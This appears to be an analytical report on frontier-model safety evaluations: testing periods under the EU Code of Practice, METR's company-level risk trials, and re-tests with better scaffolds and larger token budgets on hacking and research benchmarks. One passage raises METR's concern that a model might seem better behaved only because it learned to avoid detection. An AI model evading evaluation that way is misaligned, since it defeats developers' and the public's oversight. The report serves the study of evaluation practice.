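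In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), has an appendix on testing resources. As miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", which is less strict than a fixed minimum. AEF-1, a 2025 standard on evaluations, uses the same figure and describes it as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which would surely have included the first reasoning models.

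Nearly all the periods in the two tables were too short by this measure. GPT-5 came closest, with exactly 20 working days between METR's first access and the release, although METR finished its evaluation sooner.

The code also requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, so a company that tests a new kind of model with an unsuitable scaffold could wrongly conclude that the model is no more capable than an older one.

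### From testing models to assessing companies

METR (2025) announced in November that it would start assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of focusing on individual models. This partly avoids the problem of short pre-release tests, because the timing no longer depends on the release date.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first trial, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its AI was improving.

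Unlike with some of METR's earlier evaluations, the companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the trial without anyone announcing its departure. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they shared, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

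METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the process. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. A reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the trial to hold companies robustly to account.

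OpenAI again made its approval a condition when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but METR otherwise had far better access than it had to o1. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. It also updated its answers to METR's questions from the company-level trial.

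METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, which it understood to be a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even this much access could not resolve METR's concern that a future model might seem better behaved only because it had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that conventional pre-release tests cannot check for this because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR has had some access of this kind at Anthropic, where it tested how well the company monitors its internal AI agents. Amazon has also joined other companies in METR's trial risk assessments.

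## Did later tests with more effort find abilities that the first tests missed?

Later tests did find missed ability in o1. The released version nearly doubled its score on one research test when it ran in a scaffold that kept it from quitting early. There is much less published evidence of missed ability for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate of o3's time horizon rose by 29% after the release, but mainly because METR changed its tasks. METR also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's own coding scaffold and saw no major improvement.

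A later score can differ from an earlier one because of a better scaffold, more computation per attempt, a different checkpoint or a different set of tasks. A better scaffold or more computation can reveal an ability that the model already had. A different checkpoint or set of tasks changes the model or the test itself, so we can't infer from the new score what the first test missed.

### o1 when it could not stop early

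In OpenAI's benchmark *PaperBench* (2025), an agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. OpenAI wrote a marking scheme for each of the 20 papers with one of that paper's authors, and a language model grades the work against a total of 8,316 small requirements. Each agent had a graphics processor, web access and up to 12 hours per paper, and attempted each paper three times.

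| Model | Basic scaffold | Scaffold without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

In the basic scaffold, o1 often stopped early with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Kwa and colleagues had found the same behavior in half of the failed o1 runs they read. The second scaffold removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work piece by piece. The model, papers and time limit stayed the same, so the scaffold explains the gain.

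Some of that gain comes from extra computation, since an agent that can't stop uses more of its time. But o1 gained little from having 36 hours per paper instead of 12, reaching only 26.0%. On four papers that OpenAI graded at several points during the run, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people with PhD-level training in machine learning overtook it after about a day. o1 apparently had to be made to keep working through the first hour, and then couldn't find ways to improve its work.

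Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse in the scaffold that helped o1, probably because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models. OpenAI suspected that Claude would have beaten o1 again in a basic scaffold that only prevented early stopping. As in METR's tests, which of the two models did better depended on the scaffold.

The choice of checkpoint can affect scores as much as the scaffold does. On SWE-bench Verified, the final o1-preview scored 13 percentage points higher than the near-final version, while the better scaffold raised o1's score on *PaperBench* by 11 points. *PaperBench* tested the o1 version dated 17 December 2024. OpenAI published no *PaperBench* score for the near-final checkpoint behind o1's original risk ratings, so we don't know how close that checkpoint would have come to the later version's 24.4%.

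### A few weeks of work on a hacking agent

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, tested OpenAI's models on 85 hacking challenges at high-school level. Their first agent was limited to ten actions per challenge, a record of the last five, and the first 500 characters of each output. Even so, o1-preview solved 57% of the challenges with one attempt at each, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

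Over several weeks, the researchers gave the agent its full history, more turns, the software it kept trying to use and a fixed format for its commands. They also had it write out its reasoning before each action. In their best agent, GPT-4o chose the actions and o1-preview wrote a plan partway through. This agent solved 81 of the 85 challenges within five attempts.

Most of this gain came from the scaffold. GPT-4o solved 43 challenges in ten attempts with the first agent, and 79 in five attempts with the improved agent when GPT-4o also wrote the plan. Having o1-preview write the plan instead added only two. Removing the fixed command format reduced the number solved by eight, which shows that badly formatted commands can hide a model's ability.

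Because of the cost, Turtayev and colleagues didn't give o1-preview repeated attempts, and they published no score for o1-preview taking the actions itself in the improved scaffold. Their study is good evidence that early hacking tests could miss a lot of ability, but it doesn't measure how much those tests missed in o1-preview. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven looked easy. They still considered the improvement genuine.

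### Why o3's time horizon went up

METR's first time horizon for o3, published in April 2025, was about 90 minutes, and the current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives about 110. In January 2026, METR revised its estimate for o3 from 94 minutes to 121, and its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 60.

METR had enlarged and corrected its set of tasks at the same time as it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK institute developed. The move also slightly changed the scaffolds and prompts. METR ran both models in all four combinations of task set and software. The table gives the time horizons in minutes.

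| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. The new software lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Taking the geometric mean in each case gives

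- tasks: √(1.23 × 1.53) ≈ 1.37, a rise of 37%
- software: √(0.83 × 1.03) ≈ 0.92, a fall of 8%

So the rise in o3's estimated time horizon is not evidence that METR had elicited more ability from the model. In the same update, the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though that model had not become worse.

All four figures for o3 fall within the error range of the first figure, 48 to 165 minutes. But when METR compared scores task by task, o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. METR took this as reasonable evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score hardly changed, which is reassuring about the measurement, but neither change to the test setup was a serious attempt to raise its score.

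Changes in the analysis can also affect these numbers. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

There is no comparable before-and-after figure for o1 because METR's first result and its later time horizon measured different things. Old models also get harder to re-test. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It ran o1-preview on the new tasks in the old software before the model was withdrawn.

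### Did better scaffolds keep adding as much?

METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds held models back, as readers often suspected because companies put so much work into their own coding agents. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then resampled the results many times to estimate how often the company's scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%.

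METR then raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. It had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and seen no major improvement. This is the most direct evidence that METR's first result did not greatly underestimate that model, although METR described these early trials only briefly. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for users who check in on the agent, and METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

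*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the share of tasks solved by at most eight percentage points.

The dates may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large gains for o1 and GPT-4o. UK AISI compared the best outside scaffolds with a basic one on SWE-bench and found the biggest difference in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since shown signs of closing, but UK AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark had become too easy. Developers may have begun training their models to do what the scaffolds had done, such as checking work and recovering from errors. If so, OpenAI released o1 at about the time when a tester's choice of scaffold mattered most.

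### How far do scores rise with more tokens?

In 2026, hacking tests with larger budgets found abilities that most tests' budgets were too small to reveal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular ran private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

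Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. In the institute's example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens per attempt to gain another 25 points.

This may apply less to the first reasoning models. AISI wrote that before November 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. Older models did gain from larger token budgets, but less than newer ones.

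Of o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only o3 appears in the institute's later comparison. McFadyen and colleagues included it among ten models with results on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. But their test for "still improving" is easy to pass. They calculated

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

and counted a curve as flat only if the growth was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs per challenge there are 355 runs, so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would be enough to pass. o3's first testers may well have missed some hacking ability by stopping its runs too soon, but this result doesn't show that they missed much.

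The effect is large for the newest models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* looked at the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for frontier models. The estimated trend in this length among models from the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

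A fixed token budget understates these horizons because longer tasks need more tokens and so run out first. The institute found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. This probably mattered less for o3 in METR's tests, because the institute estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and METR allowed o3 up to 16 million.

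### Where the gains level off

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much six models gained from exceeding the usual budget on five other benchmarks. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, so all came out after o3. Where published budgets varied, the table uses the largest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
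| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. The gains beyond the usual budgets were small because those budgets were already large enough to capture most of that improvement. On HealthBench, however, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and very little when it gets no useful feedback.

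Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends on help that a real user might not have. Models gained 15.5 points when the scaffold included feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. As with pass@k, both figures also count a question as correct if any of the model's answers was right, even if it later changed its answer.

Other studies found little or no benefit in some settings:

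- In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. That looks like a clear sign of a budget that was too small, but doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly changed the success rate. The model was just using a lot of tokens on challenges it couldn't solve.
- Turtayev and colleagues tried an agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel, and it did no better than their simpler one.
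- *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly. On a test of defensive security work, the best model used roughly a tenth of the tokens that some weaker ones did.
- *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that do AI research. More tokens helped on easier tasks, but on harder ones the agents spent them refining the strategy they had started with, even when the task needed a different one.

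The last finding resembles o1's behaviour on *PaperBench*, where the model did most of its useful work in the first hour. An evaluator can check whether a budget is large enough by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the score underestimates the model's ability. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the model has reached its limit, because a better scaffold might raise the score further.

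### Would any risk rating have changed?

The most likely case of a missed ability is o1's autonomy, which OpenAI rated Low. OpenAI later rated o3-mini Medium, mainly because of its score in a scaffold with tools. Without tools, o1 had scored slightly higher than o3-mini. With good tools, the released o1 might therefore have reached Medium too, but OpenAI published no such test. A Medium rating would not have blocked the release, and nothing in the later tests suggests that o1 was close to High.

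Better elicitation raised o1's score on *PaperBench* by a factor of 1.85. If it had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet as much, Claude's result on hard software problems would have risen from 23% to about 43%, still below Anthropic's threshold of 50%. Its success rate at removing near-duplicates would have risen from 13% to about 25%, above the threshold of 20%. Anthropic could then no longer have used the near-duplicate test to rule out the ability, though exceeding the threshold would not have shown that Claude was dangerous. METR's trial with Claude Code makes a gain this large unlikely.

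OpenAI placed o3 below High for cybersecurity partly because it failed to get through a realistic network unaided. No one has published a re-run of that test with a much larger token budget. o3's result on the institute's challenges can't substitute for one, because separate challenges are easier than a long attack on a network.

A change of rating was most plausible in biology, where both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to their developers' thresholds. The re-tests described above cover hacking, software and AI research, but none repeats the biological weapons tests with more effort. As METR wrote in its report on DeepSeek-V3, there is no way to prove that elicitation can't be improved further. No published evidence settles whether o3 should have been rated High for biology, or whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have had level 3 safeguards.
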